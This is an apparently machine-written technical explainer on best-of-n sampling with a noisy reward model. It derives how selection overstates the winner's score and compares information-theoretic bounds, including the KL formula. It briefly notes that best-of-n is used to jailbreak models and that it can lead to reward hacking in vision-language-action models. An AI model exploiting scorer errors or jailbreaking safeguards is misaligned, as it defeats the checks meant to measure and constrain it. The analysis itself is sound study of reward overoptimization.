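# Best-of-n sampling as a worked case of bounded selection against a noisy reward

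## Choosing the best of n samples by a score that contains error

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better outputs from a generative model without retraining it. The model produces n outputs for the same prompt, a scoring function rates each one, and the system returns the output with the highest score. Some authors call this rejection sampling or reranking. The scoring function is usually a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which outputs people would prefer, because asking people to compare every batch would be too slow and expensive. But reward models make mistakes, so an output can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually for both reasons.

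### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose someone asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the system samples four answers. The following invented numbers give each answer's true quality and its score on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answer | True quality | Score | Scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 7.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 6.5 | 8.5 | +2.0 |
| D | 4.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

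Answer C is selected because it has the highest score. Its quality is half a point above the average of the four, though B is better. C's score is 2.5 points above the average score, and two of those points are error. The four errors average zero, so the scorer does not overrate answers in general. C's score is too high because selecting the highest score favors answers with positive errors.

The four answers are drawn from a distribution over outputs called the *base policy*, where "policy" means a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The *best-of-n policy* is the distribution of the output that the system keeps. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write the procedure as drawing n independent outputs from the base policy, then choosing the index k of the output with the largest reward. When n = 1, the two policies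 are the same.

The *proxy reward* is the score used to choose among the samples, and the *scoring error* is the proxy reward minus the true quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) writes this as S = R + ε, where S is the proxy reward, R is the true quality and ε is the scoring error. The standard deviation of ε under the base policy, written σ, is the typical size of the error before selection.

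What matters most is the *overstatement*, the expected scoring error of the chosen output:

overstatement = E[score of the winner − true quality of the winner]

The +2.0 in the table is the error in a single run. The overstatement is the average of that error over many runs, each with new answers. Statisticians call it selection bias, or the winner's curse. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, study it in cases where an analyst computes many results and reports the most striking one. In their example, a researcher with blood samples from 1,000 people checks 2,000 genes and reports the one whose activity correlates best with weight change. That correlation tends to shrink in a new sample. The genes correspond to the answers in the table, and the noise in the correlations to the scorer's mistakes.

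Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, as Gui and colleagues stress, so lowering every score by one point does not change the winner. We can therefore subtract any constant offset and take the errors to average zero under the base policy, so that the overstatement measures only the effect of selection. "True quality" is itself an idealisation. In a post on Goodhart's law (when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure), OpenAI works with a true objective that the experimenter can observe, but concedes that in practice even human preferences can miss what people care about.

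### What the method is for

People use best-of-n because it needs no training and works with almost any model. OpenAI found it competitive with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to raise the reward. In WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions by browsing the web, taking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI adds that the 64 attempts could also visit many more websites, which may explain part of the gap. Beirami and colleagues list further uses. Meta's Llama 2 team trained the model on its own winning answers. Some researchers use best-of-n as a baseline when studying how much a model gains from extra computation at answering time, and others use it to jailbreak models, which means getting them to produce what their safety training should prevent. Best-of-n is also used in robotics, with models that turn images and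 instructions into movements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in these models, the top-scoring candidate is more often an overrated one as n grows.

Because best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring sample, its winners come disproportionately from the top of the score distribution. The chance that at least one of 64 draws lands in the top one per cent of scores is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%, so nearly half of all winners at n = 64 come from that top one per cent. Gui and colleagues conclude that a reward model can do well on an accuracy test that averages over all outputs and still go wrong in the region where best-of-n finds its winners. In some experiments true quality rises with n at first and then falls, a pattern that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes as a common trend.

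### Entropy, nats and bits

To ask how much error a choice can exploit, one needs a measure of how much choosing goes on. Information theory supplies one. The *entropy* of a random quantity X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The entropy of a quantity with m possible values ranges from zero, when it always takes the same value, to log m, when all values are equally likely. In best-of-n, the relevant quantity is the index of the winning sample. The n samples are drawn independently from one distribution, so before anyone looks at the scores, each index is equally likely to win, and the entropy of the index is log n.

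The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits and base e gives nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Choosing one of 4 answers carries at most 2 bits (1.39 nats), one of 16 at most 4 bits (2.77 nats), and one of 64 at most 6 bits (4.16 nats). "Log n bits" is therefore correct only with base-2 logarithms. Work on best-of-n mostly uses natural logarithms, as Beirami and colleagues do throughout, so log n there is in nats. Putting bits into a formula written for nats makes the result 1.44 times too large, or 1.20 times if the formula takes the square root of the information.

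### Mutual information

*Mutual information* is how much knowing one random quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. It is symmetric, so Y tells exactly as much about X as X does about Y.

The relevant mutual information is between the index of the winner and the list of scoring errors. If four answers have exactly equal quality, the errors alone decide which one wins. Someone who knew all four errors could name the winner with certainty, so the mutual information is the full 2 bits. If the rule instead picks at random between the two highest scores, as in one of Russo and Zou's examples, knowing the errors still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and the mutual information drops to 1 bit. If the four answers differ so much in quality that no error could change their order, the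 index still has 2 bits of entropy, but knowing the errors doesn't help predict it, so the mutual information is zero.

Russo and Zou call this quantity *information usage*, and they call the information "bad" because the quantity measures how much noise, rather than signal, influenced the choice. The sky example falls between the extremes. Quality influenced the choice, but without its error of +2.0, answer C would only have tied with B at 6.5.

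### KL divergence

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution lies from another. For a new distribution q and an old one p,

D(q ‖ p) = E[log(q(y) / p(y))], with y drawn from q.

It is the average log-ratio of new to old probability, taken under the new distribution. The order of the two distributions matters, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) shows with dice. Let p be a fair die and q a loaded one that lands only on even numbers. Each even face is twice as likely under q as under p, so D(q ‖ p) = log 2, which is 1 bit. D(p ‖ q) is infinite, because a fair die sometimes shows a 3 and the loaded die never does.

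For best-of-n, q is the best-of-n policy and p is the base policy. Selection can only return something that the base policy produced, so the KL divergence of q from p cannot be infinite. OpenAI treats this divergence as the amount of optimisation applied, and most of the literature computes it as log n − (n−1)/n, which grows slowly with n. OpenAI estimates that best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

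### Sub-Gaussian errors

Information alone does not fix the size of the overstatement. One choice among 16 does little damage if no error exceeds half a point, and a great deal if one answer in 20 has an error of a thousand points. Some assumption about large errors has to come in, and the standard one is that errors are *sub-Gaussian*. For an error ε with mean zero this requires

E[e^(λε)] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ.

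The left side is the moment generating function of the error, in which the exponential gives large values of ε heavy weight. The right side is the same function for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the condition makes large errors, roughly speaking, at least as rare as a Gaussian would. Such errors are very rare under a Gaussian, which has about 99.7% of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean, according to the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023).

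Every bounded error satisfies the condition for some σ, but that σ may be much larger than the error's standard deviation. Suppose a scorer is right 999 times in 1,000 and one point too high otherwise. Its error has a standard deviation of about 0.03, yet after subtracting the mean, the condition holds only for σ of about 0.27 or more. The difference matters because choosing the highest-scoring sample favors rare, large mistakes.

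### The index and the output distribution

Mutual information, as used here, measures how much one can learn about the errors from the index of the winner, while KL divergence measures how far the distribution of outputs moves. They are easy to confuse because neither can exceed log n in best-of-n, but one can be large when the other is zero.

With a perfect scorer, every error is zero, so the index of the chosen sample carries no information about the errors, even though selection may shift the outputs a long way towards the good ones. If a model instead produces the same sentence four times and the grader's marks vary randomly from one reading to the next, the errors alone pick the winner, and the index carries 2 bits about them. The output distribution doesn't change, since the user receives the same sentence whichever copy wins, but the winning score is still too high on average. A small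 KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a small overstatement when the grader's marks vary between readings.

### Fixed and fresh errors

A *fixed* error is the same every time the scorer scores the same output. A frozen reward model, whose weights no longer change, has fixed errors. If it overrates answer C by two points today, it will do so tomorrow. With such a model, the randomness comes from which answers the base policy produces. A *fresh* error is redrawn at each scoring. Russo and Zou mean fresh errors, since they define noise as whatever changes when someone collects the data again.

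Fresh errors are common where a language model acts as the grader. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. Both runs used temperature zero, which should remove randomness from the model's choice of words. The verdict (win, loss or tie) still changed on 21.2% of prompts, though the overall score moved by only about one point because changes in the two directions nearly cancelled. The verdict changed on 43.4% of the prompts with no margin between the answers, compared with about 5% of those with the widest margins. This pattern is bad for best-of-n, where the choice is often between a few nearly equal samples at the top.

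How much a grader varies depends on the model. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus gave practically identical marks in three runs at temperature zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not, though the test covered only 15 graded items. Whether an error is fixed or fresh can also depend on the grading procedure. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two smaller OpenAI models judge the same comparisons 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. But the order of the two answers was random in each trial, and one of the models tended to favour whichever answer came first. Such a preference is a fixed error if the order stays the same, but it behaves like a fresh one if the order is shuffled each time.

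Averaging k independent scorings shrinks the fresh part of the error by a factor of √k and leaves the fixed part unchanged. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, observed this with 12 models that graded 2,377 student essays several times over. Repetition soon made a grader's marks consistent with each other but brought them no closer to human marks. The models also differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Best-of-n ignores constant offsets, so a uniform severity would not affect which sample it picks. After Sunkavalli corrected for severity, however, the models still disagreed about particular essays, and selection can exploit errors that differ from one candidate to the next.

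Scoring the winner again can reveal an error only if the error is fresh, meaning that it changes with each scoring. If C's extra two points were a fresh error, a second score would be 6.5 on average. If they were a fixed error, the reward model would give 8.5 again, and only an independent judgement of quality could reveal the overstatement.

With either kind of error, a larger n gives selection more errors to choose among, while the information in the choice grows only as log n. If the candidates are equally good and the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected overstatement stays below σ√(2 log n), which is about 2.4σ at n = 16. This bound depends on the Gaussian assumption as much as on n, and developers seldom know how a reward model's largest errors are distributed.

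## Equally good candidates with Gaussian scoring errors

Suppose all n candidates are equally good, and the scorer gives each one its true quality plus an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The candidate with the largest error wins, and its score is too high by that error. The expected overstatement is therefore the expected value of the largest of n such errors. Selection doesn't improve quality, because the candidates are all equally good.

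When candidates are equally good, we can calculate exactly how much the winner's score is overstated and compare the result with upper bounds from information theory, though real candidates are rarely so evenly matched. If 16 differently worded answers are of equal quality and a frozen reward model scores them with Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be about 1.77 points too high on average. The bound based on the information in the choice is 2.35 points, and the one based on the KL formula is 1.92.

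### The expected largest error

With two candidates the calculation takes a few lines. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

If a and b are the two errors, the first term averages zero. The difference a − b is Gaussian with standard deviation σ√2, and the absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so |a − b| averages 2σ/√π. Half of that is the overstatement:

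E[max(a, b)] = σ/√π ≈ 0.564σ

With three candidates, the three pairwise distances between the errors add up to twice the distance from the smallest error to the largest. Each pairwise distance averages 2σ/√π, so the distance from smallest to largest averages 3σ/√π. Gaussian errors are symmetric about zero, so the largest lies as far above zero on average as the smallest lies below it. The average overstatement is therefore half the average distance from smallest to largest, which is 3σ/(2√π), or about 0.846σ.

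After that the formulas get ugly. *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (2019) gives the value for n = 5 as 5/(2π^(3/2)) · arccos(−23/27), about 1.163, in units of σ, and remarks that no closed form seems to be known for general n. What one can always write down is an integral:

E[max] = σ ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the density of a standard Gaussian and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. The integrand describes one of the n errors taking the value x while the other n − 1 fall below it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares a dozen ways of getting the number, recommends numerical integration, which a computer does easily. It lists the results up to n = 200, including 1.42σ for n = 8, 1.77σ for n = 16 and 2.34σ for n = 64.

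For large n there is an expansion, which *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) credits to the statistician Harald Cramér:

E[max]/σ = √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π − 2γ)/√(8 log n) + O(1/log n)

where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The leading term comes from how quickly Gaussian tails fall. The chance that an error exceeds tσ is roughly e^(−t²/2), and this drops to 1/n at t = √(2 log n), so one would expect about one of the n errors to reach that far. The true tail is smaller than e^(−t²/2) by a factor of about t√(2π), so the largest error usually falls short of √(2 log n). That shortfall produces the terms log log n and log 4π. The constant γ enters through the shape of the distribution. As Kabluchko, Litvak and Zaporozhets (2015), in *Mean width of regular polytopes and expected maxima of correlated Gaussian variables*, explain, the largest of many Gaussians,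 suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side and a mean of γ.

The correction shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. At n = 1000, the leading term √(2 log n) is 3.72, the two-term expansion gives 3.27, and the exact value is 3.24. At ten billion samples, the leading term is 6.79 and the exact value is 6.45. The estimate σ√(2 log n) is therefore noticeably too high at every n a developer could use in practice.

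It does have the right order of growth, though. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) quotes a lower bound due to Kamath, σ√(log n)/√(π log 2), which is exact at n = 2. If the choice among n candidates carries b = log₂ n bits, the overstatement is at least σ√(b/π) and, by the bound proved below, at most about 1.18σ√b.

### Russo and Zou's bound

There is a short proof that the overstatement cannot exceed σ√(2 log n), and it doesn't mention information at all. Kabluchko and colleagues include it for completeness. For any t > 0,

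e^(t·E[max]) ≤ E[e^(t·max)] ≤ Σ E[e^(tεᵢ)] = n·e^(t²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which holds because the exponential is convex. The second bounds the largest of n positive numbers by their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max] ≤ (log n)/t + tσ²/2, and t = √(2 log n)/σ minimizes the right side.

In this proof log n is just a count of candidates. Russo and Zou replace the count by the mutual information I between the index of the winner and the list of errors, which can be much smaller. If every error has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then under any selection rule

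overstatement ≤ σ√(2I)

The proof has four steps. Two of them are loose, and together they account for the whole gap between 2.35σ and 1.77σ in the example.

Write T for the index of the winner and ε for the list of all n errors. Learning that candidate i won changes the distribution of ε, and the mutual information is the average size of that change, measured as a KL divergence:

I = Σ P(T = i) · D(ε given T = i ‖ ε)

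Next, throw away every error except the winner's own. A divergence between two distributions can only shrink when one looks at part of the data (the *data processing inequality*), so

I ≥ Σ P(T = i) · Dᵢ, where Dᵢ = D(εᵢ given T = i ‖ εᵢ)

The third step turns a divergence into a statement about averages. For any distributions P and Q, and any function X for which the terms make sense,

D(P ‖ Q) ≥ E_P[X] − log E_Q[e^X]

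This is half of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. To see why it holds, reweight Q by the factor e^X, divide by a constant so that the probabilities again add up to one, and call the result Q′. The left side minus the right side is then exactly D(P ‖ Q′), and a KL divergence is never negative. Now let Q be the ordinary distribution of εᵢ, let P be its distribution when candidate i wins, and let X = λεᵢ. Write Δᵢ for the average error of candidate i when it wins. The sub-Gaussian condition limits the last term to λ²σ²/2, so

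Dᵢ ≥ λΔᵢ − λ²σ²/2

This holds for every λ. The best choice is λ = Δᵢ/σ², which gives Dᵢ ≥ Δᵢ²/(2σ²).

The last step is to average over the winners. The information I is at least the average of Δ² divided by 2σ², and the average of Δ² is at least the square of the average of Δ. The average of Δ is the overstatement, so I ≥ (overstatement)²/(2σ²), which rearranges to the bound.

When the candidates are equally good, the winner depends only on the scoring errors. The mutual information I then equals the full entropy of the winner's index, log n, and Russo and Zou's bound becomes the familiar σ√(2 log n). They note that the bound and the exact value approach each other as n grows, though at ten billion samples the bound is still 5% too high.

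Picking at random between the two highest of 16 scores carries one bit less information about the errors than picking the highest. Russo and Zou's bound for picking at random among the top m₀ of m candidates is σ√(2 log(m/m₀)), which is 2.04σ here. The exact overstatement falls from 1.77σ to 1.53σ. No quality is lost, because the candidates are equally good.

### The KL formula and the transport inequality

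Russo and Zou's bound includes information about all n errors, although only the winner's error contributes to the overstatement. Including only the information about the winner leads to the KL formula, log n − (n−1)/n.

To derive it, give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below it. If the scores are continuous and never tie, the rank of a single sample is uniform. The highest of n independent ranks lies below u only if all of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

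density of the top rank = n·u^(n−1)

The density under the base policy is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u. For n = 16, the best output becomes 16 times as likely, one at about the 83rd percentile stays equally likely, and one at the median becomes 2,048 times less likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor under the new distribution:

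D = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du
  = log n + (n−1) ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du
  = log n − (n−1)/n

Integration by parts shows that the integral in the second line is −1/n. The result is smaller than log n because the factor reaches n only at the top rank, and most winners come from slightly below it. The result does not depend on the distribution of the scores, since ranks are uniform for any distribution.

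Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, reaches the same integral by comparing the scores with exponential random variables. He also states that the formula is exact if the reward gives every output a different score and has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. With ties or only a few possible outputs, the formula may be just an upper bound.

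Because the candidates are equally good, each score is the error plus a constant, so ranking outputs by score is the same as ranking them by error. The formula therefore also gives the divergence of the winner's error distribution from that of an ordinary sample. For n = 16, this divergence is 1.84 nats, while log n is 2.77 nats.

To turn this divergence into a bound on the overstatement, Mroueh uses a *transport inequality*. Such inequalities are named after optimal transport, the study of how cheaply one can move probability from one distribution to another. If the reward r is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the base policy, then for any other policy π whose divergence from it is finite,

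|average of r under π − average of r under the base policy| ≤ σ√(2·D(π ‖ base policy))

Its proof is the third step of Russo and Zou's argument, applied once to the whole output distribution. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality with X = λ(r − its base average) shows that the gain in r is at most D/λ + λσ²/2, and the best λ is √(2D)/σ. Substituting the KL formula gives

overstatement ≤ σ√(2(log n − (n−1)/n))

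In the rest of this section, the *KL bound* refers to this bound and the *log n bound* refers to σ√(2 log n). Mroueh states his version for the gain in reward, which is the same quantity here because the gain is entirely scoring error, and describes it as a refinement of the classical log n bound. His inequality also covers models trained with reinforcement learning. He argues that if the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the base policy, no algorithm can gain more reward for a given KL divergence than the inequality allows.

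### What the losers' errors carry

The two bounds differ only in the amount of information under the square root. The KL bound has (n−1)/n fewer nats, which is half a nat for two candidates and almost one nat when n is large. The difference comes from the *chain rule* for KL divergence, which splits the divergence of a pair of quantities into the divergence of one plus the average divergence of the other once the first is known. Here the pair is the winner's error and the errors of the n − 1 losers.

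Candidate i wins with probability 1/n, so learning that it won multiplies the density of every outcome still possible by n. The total is the average logarithm of that factor, which is log n.

The winner's own error contributes log n − (n−1)/n, by the calculation above.

For the losers, suppose someone already knows that the winner has rank u. Each of the other n − 1 samples must then lie below u, and for n − 1 ordinary samples that would have had probability u^(n−1). Learning it is worth −log u^(n−1), or −(n−1) log u. The average of −log u over the distribution of the winner's rank is 1/n, by the same integral as before, so

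information about the losers' errors, given the winner's = (n−1)/n

Each rejected candidate accounts for 1/n of a nat. With two candidates, the choice carries 0.69 nats of information, of which 0.50 concern the rejected candidate's error and 0.19 concern the selected candidate's error. This is why the log n bound is more than twice the exact overstatement at n = 2. The rejected candidates' share of the information falls to about a third with 16 candidates and 14% with 1,000.

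Russo and Zou say their bound can be loose because of this step, which discards everything but the winner's own error. In their extreme example, a rule uses only the first candidate's error to decide which of the others to select. The choice can carry a lot of information about the errors, but all of it is about a candidate the rule never picks, so if the errors are independent, the overstatement is zero.

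The log n bound is looser than the KL bound, but it also covers cases where the samples are not independent, which the KL formula assumes they are. Suppose two candidates always have opposite errors, ε and −ε. The winner's error is then |ε|, which averages √(2/π)·σ, or 0.80σ. That is above the KL bound for n = 2, which is 0.62σ, and below the log n bound of 1.18σ. The winner's error determines the loser's, so all log 2 = 0.69 nats concern the winner.

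Dependence of this kind cannot help much when n is large. Kabluchko and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian errors with equal variances, the ratio of the largest possible expected maximum to its value for independent errors tends to 1 as n grows. They also study a conjecture that this ratio never exceeds √(n/(n−1)), which they call surprisingly hard and leave open. The bound is √2 for two candidates, which opposite errors attain exactly, and would be 1.03 for 16. In practice errors are more likely to be positively correlated, because a reward model may overrate all the answers to one prompt by a similar amount. Only the part of the error that differs between answers then affects selection.

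### The exact value and the two bounds

The following table gives the overstatement and both bounds in units of σ.

| n | Exact overstatement | KL bound | log n bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.03 |
| 1000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |

The KL bound is 10% too high at n = 2, 8% at n = 16 and 6% at n = 1,000, which is close for a bound that uses nothing about the errors except their sub-Gaussian parameter. The log n bound is 109%, 33% and 15% too high at the same values of n. Leaving out the losing candidates' information therefore removes most of the excess at every n in the table.

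Both bounds hold for any sub-Gaussian errors with the same σ, while the exact column applies only to Gaussian errors. If errors can't exceed some limit, the winner's error eventually levels off as n grows, but the bounds keep rising. The information bounds work well for Gaussian errors, but they don't apply to errors with heavier tails, which violate the sub-Gaussian assumption.

### Why the KL bound is still too high

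The rest of the gap comes from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Its two sides differ by D(P ‖ Q′), where P is the distribution of the winner's error and Q′ is the ordinary error distribution reweighted by e^(λε). When the ordinary distribution is Gaussian, Q′ is also Gaussian, with the same standard deviation and its mean moved to λσ². The transport inequality is therefore exact for Gaussian errors only if selection shifts the whole bell curve to the right without changing its shape.

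A direct check confirms this. A Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ has a divergence of m²/(2σ²) from the same Gaussian centred on zero. Substituting that divergence into the transport inequality gives a bound of exactly m.

The largest of n Gaussian errors does not have that shape. It is narrower, with a standard deviation of about 0.83σ for two candidates and a little over 0.4σ for 100. It is also lopsided, with a longer tail on the high side. Narrowing a distribution and skewing it both add to the KL divergence, but neither raises the average. Setting λ to the overstatement divided by σ² gives an exact account of the cost:

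log n − (n−1)/n = (overstatement)²/(2σ²) + D(winner's error ‖ Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation σ)

Together with the chain rule, this splits the log n nats in the choice into the three amounts in the following table. Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| n | log n | Raising the winner's average error | Changing its shape | Losers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
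| 4 | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.56 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.14 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 1000 | 6.91 | 5.25 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Only the information in the middle column, which raises the winner's average error, produces overstatement. It makes up less than a quarter of the total at n = 2 and about three quarters at n = 1000. The losers' part never exceeds one nat. The part that changes the shape of the winner's error distribution grows without bound, but slowly. Cramér's expansion implies that for large n it is close to ½ log log n − 0.31, which is about one nat at a million samples. Both parts approach zero as a fraction of log n, so the bounds become exact in the limit.

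When the candidates are equally good, ideal reinforcement learning would overstate quality slightly more than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Mroueh gives the standard result that the policy with the highest reward for a given divergence is the base policy reweighted by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly training favors high rewards. With Gaussian rewards, this reweighting produces exactly the shifted bell curve. At a divergence of 1.84 nats, such a policy would raise the average score by 1.92σ, while best-of-16 raises it by 1.77σ, and in both cases the whole increase is error.

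Mroueh also proves a companion inequality that can use the winner's narrow spread, but it gives a looser bound here. It combines the sub-Gaussian parameter of the reward under the new policy with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. For best-of-n, the reversed divergence is n − 1 − log n, or about 94 nats at n = 100. Since a sub-Gaussian parameter can't be smaller than the standard deviation, the companion bound is nearly 6σ at best, more than twice the exact value. The reversed divergence is so large because it averages over the base policy, where outputs near the bottom of the ranking are common, while best-of-n makes those outputs almost impossible.

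### What doubling n adds

Each doubling of n adds one bit, or 0.69 nats, to the information in the choice. The overstatement grows roughly as the square root of the information, so each new bit adds less than the one before. The first seven doublings, from 1 sample to 128, add 0.56σ, 0.47σ, 0.39σ, 0.34σ, 0.30σ, 0.27σ and 0.25σ. For large n, a doubling adds about σ log 2/√(2 log n), which tends to zero, but so slowly that the total still grows without limit. The overstatement reaches one σ at 4 samples, two at 28 and three at roughly 450.

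Reducing n therefore lowers the overstatement only modestly. Cutting n from 16 to 8 lowers it by 19%, and cutting n from 128 to 64 lowers it by only 10%. But the overstatement is proportional to σ, so halving the size of the scorer's errors would halve it at any n.

If the errors are fresh and independent at each scoring, averaging repeated scores is one way to reduce the error's standard deviation. Scoring 16 candidates once and scoring 8 candidates twice both take 16 calls to the scorer. The overstatement is 1.77σ with 16 candidates scored once. With 8 candidates scored twice, averaging divides the standard deviation by √2, so the overstatement is 1.42σ/√2, or about 1.01σ. If the errors were fixed, rescoring wouldn't help, and the overstatement would fall only to 1.42σ, because there are fewer candidates. Neither reduction lowers quality here, because the candidates are equally good. When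 candidates differ in quality, generating fewer of them also gives fewer chances of finding a better one.

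## When the KL formula is only an upper bound: few answers, tied scores and fresh errors

The KL formula, log n − (n−1)/n, assumes that no two samples get the same score. That assumption fails when a language model writes the same answer twice or a grader gives two different answers the same score. In both cases the best-of-n policy stays closer to the base policy than the formula implies, so a bound on the overstatement that uses the formula is still valid but looser than necessary. Fresh errors cause the opposite problem, because selection can leave the distribution of outputs unchanged while the winner's score is still too high.

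### How an equality became an upper bound

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave the formula in a footnote, as a way to calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n "analytically". The paper compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on summaries of Reddit posts. At the same average reward, human labelers found the two methods' summaries similar in quality, but reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cited that paper's appendix and computed the divergence the same way for n up to 60,000. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) printed the formula's value for best-of-64, 3.17 nats, in a table beside divergences it estimated by sampling.

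OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law says the formula is exact if the base distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. A language model can't satisfy this, because every text it can write has some positive probability. Mroueh's list of works that assumed the equality also includes *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), apparently by mistake. The paper explains how to estimate the average reward of best-of-n from a pool of samples, but it doesn't give the KL divergence of best-of-n.

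Beirami and colleagues disproved the equality in January 2024, in a paper later published at ICML 2025. They proved that the formula is an upper bound for every n and every prompt if the model has finitely many possible outputs and no two share a reward. Later in 2024, Mroueh extended the result to tied rewards and infinite sets of outputs. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists the formula as an upper bound and credits both papers.

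The comparison with reinforcement learning still holds after this correction. If the formula overstates how far best-of-n moves the model, then a policy with a larger KL divergence than the formula gives also has a larger one than best-of-n's true value. Beirami and colleagues likewise note that published curves of reward against KL divergence are conservative for best-of-n.

### Why identical outputs lower the divergence

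For untied continuous scores, the derivation gives each sample a rank between 0 and 1 and multiplies the probability at rank u by n·u^(n−1). When the base policy has only finitely many outputs, each output occupies an interval of ranks as wide as its base probability. An output whose interval runs from a to b wins if all n ranks fall below b but not all of them fall below a:

P(output wins) = bⁿ − aⁿ

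Selection therefore multiplies the output's probability by (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a), which is the average of n·u^(n−1) over the interval. The KL formula instead uses the separate value at each rank, as if someone could tell a sample near the top of the interval from one near the bottom. But they are the same text. The formula's excess over the true divergence is

gap = Σ (bⁿ − aⁿ) · D(winner's rank within the interval ‖ uniform rank within the interval)

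where the sum runs over all outputs. A KL divergence is never negative, so neither is the gap, and the formula is an upper bound.

Mroueh proves the same inequality without adding up intervals. A score with any distribution can be written as a non-decreasing function of an exponential random variable. Because the function preserves order, applying it to the largest of n exponentials gives the score of the best-of-n winner. The divergence between the largest exponential and an ordinary one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. By the data processing inequality, applying the function to both cannot increase this divergence, and it reduces the divergence if it maps many different values to one score.

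Mroueh gets from scores back to outputs by assuming that the probability of each output given its score is the same before and after selection. Breaking ties at random satisfies this assumption, because outputs that share the top score keep their relative probabilities from the base policy.

### A model with two possible outputs

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 10 that is 1 in 1,024, and the divergence is

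D = (1023/1024) · log(2 · 1023/1024) + (1/1024) · log(2/1024) ≈ 0.685 nats

The KL formula gives 1.403 nats, about twice the true divergence. For larger n the formula keeps growing, but the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, because even always returning the better output only doubles its probability. The following table, with all values in nats, adds a model with ten equally likely outputs.

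| n | KL formula | Two outputs | Ten outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.189 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.685 | 1.361 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.693 | 2.302 |
| 1000 | 5.909 | 0.693 | 2.303 |

In general, the divergence can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the base probability of the top-scoring output. Selection favors high ranks, so it raises the top output's probability by the largest factor. Best-of-n returns that output with probability 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, so the factor is

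(1 − (1−p)ⁿ)/p

which can exceed neither n nor 1/p. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of such factors, so the largest logarithm limits it. Once np is large, the top output almost always wins, the divergence stays close to log(1/p), and the formula is too high by about log(np) − 1. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap grows at least as fast as log(np), without limit.

In the two-output model, suppose both outputs are equally good, and a frozen reward model overrates one by σ and underrates the other by σ. With ten samples, the overrated output is selected almost every time, and the overstatement is 0.998σ. The transport inequality bounds it at 1.17σ with the true divergence and 1.67σ with the formula. As n grows, the overstatement approaches σ and the bound from the true divergence levels off at 1.18σ, while the bound from the formula keeps rising.

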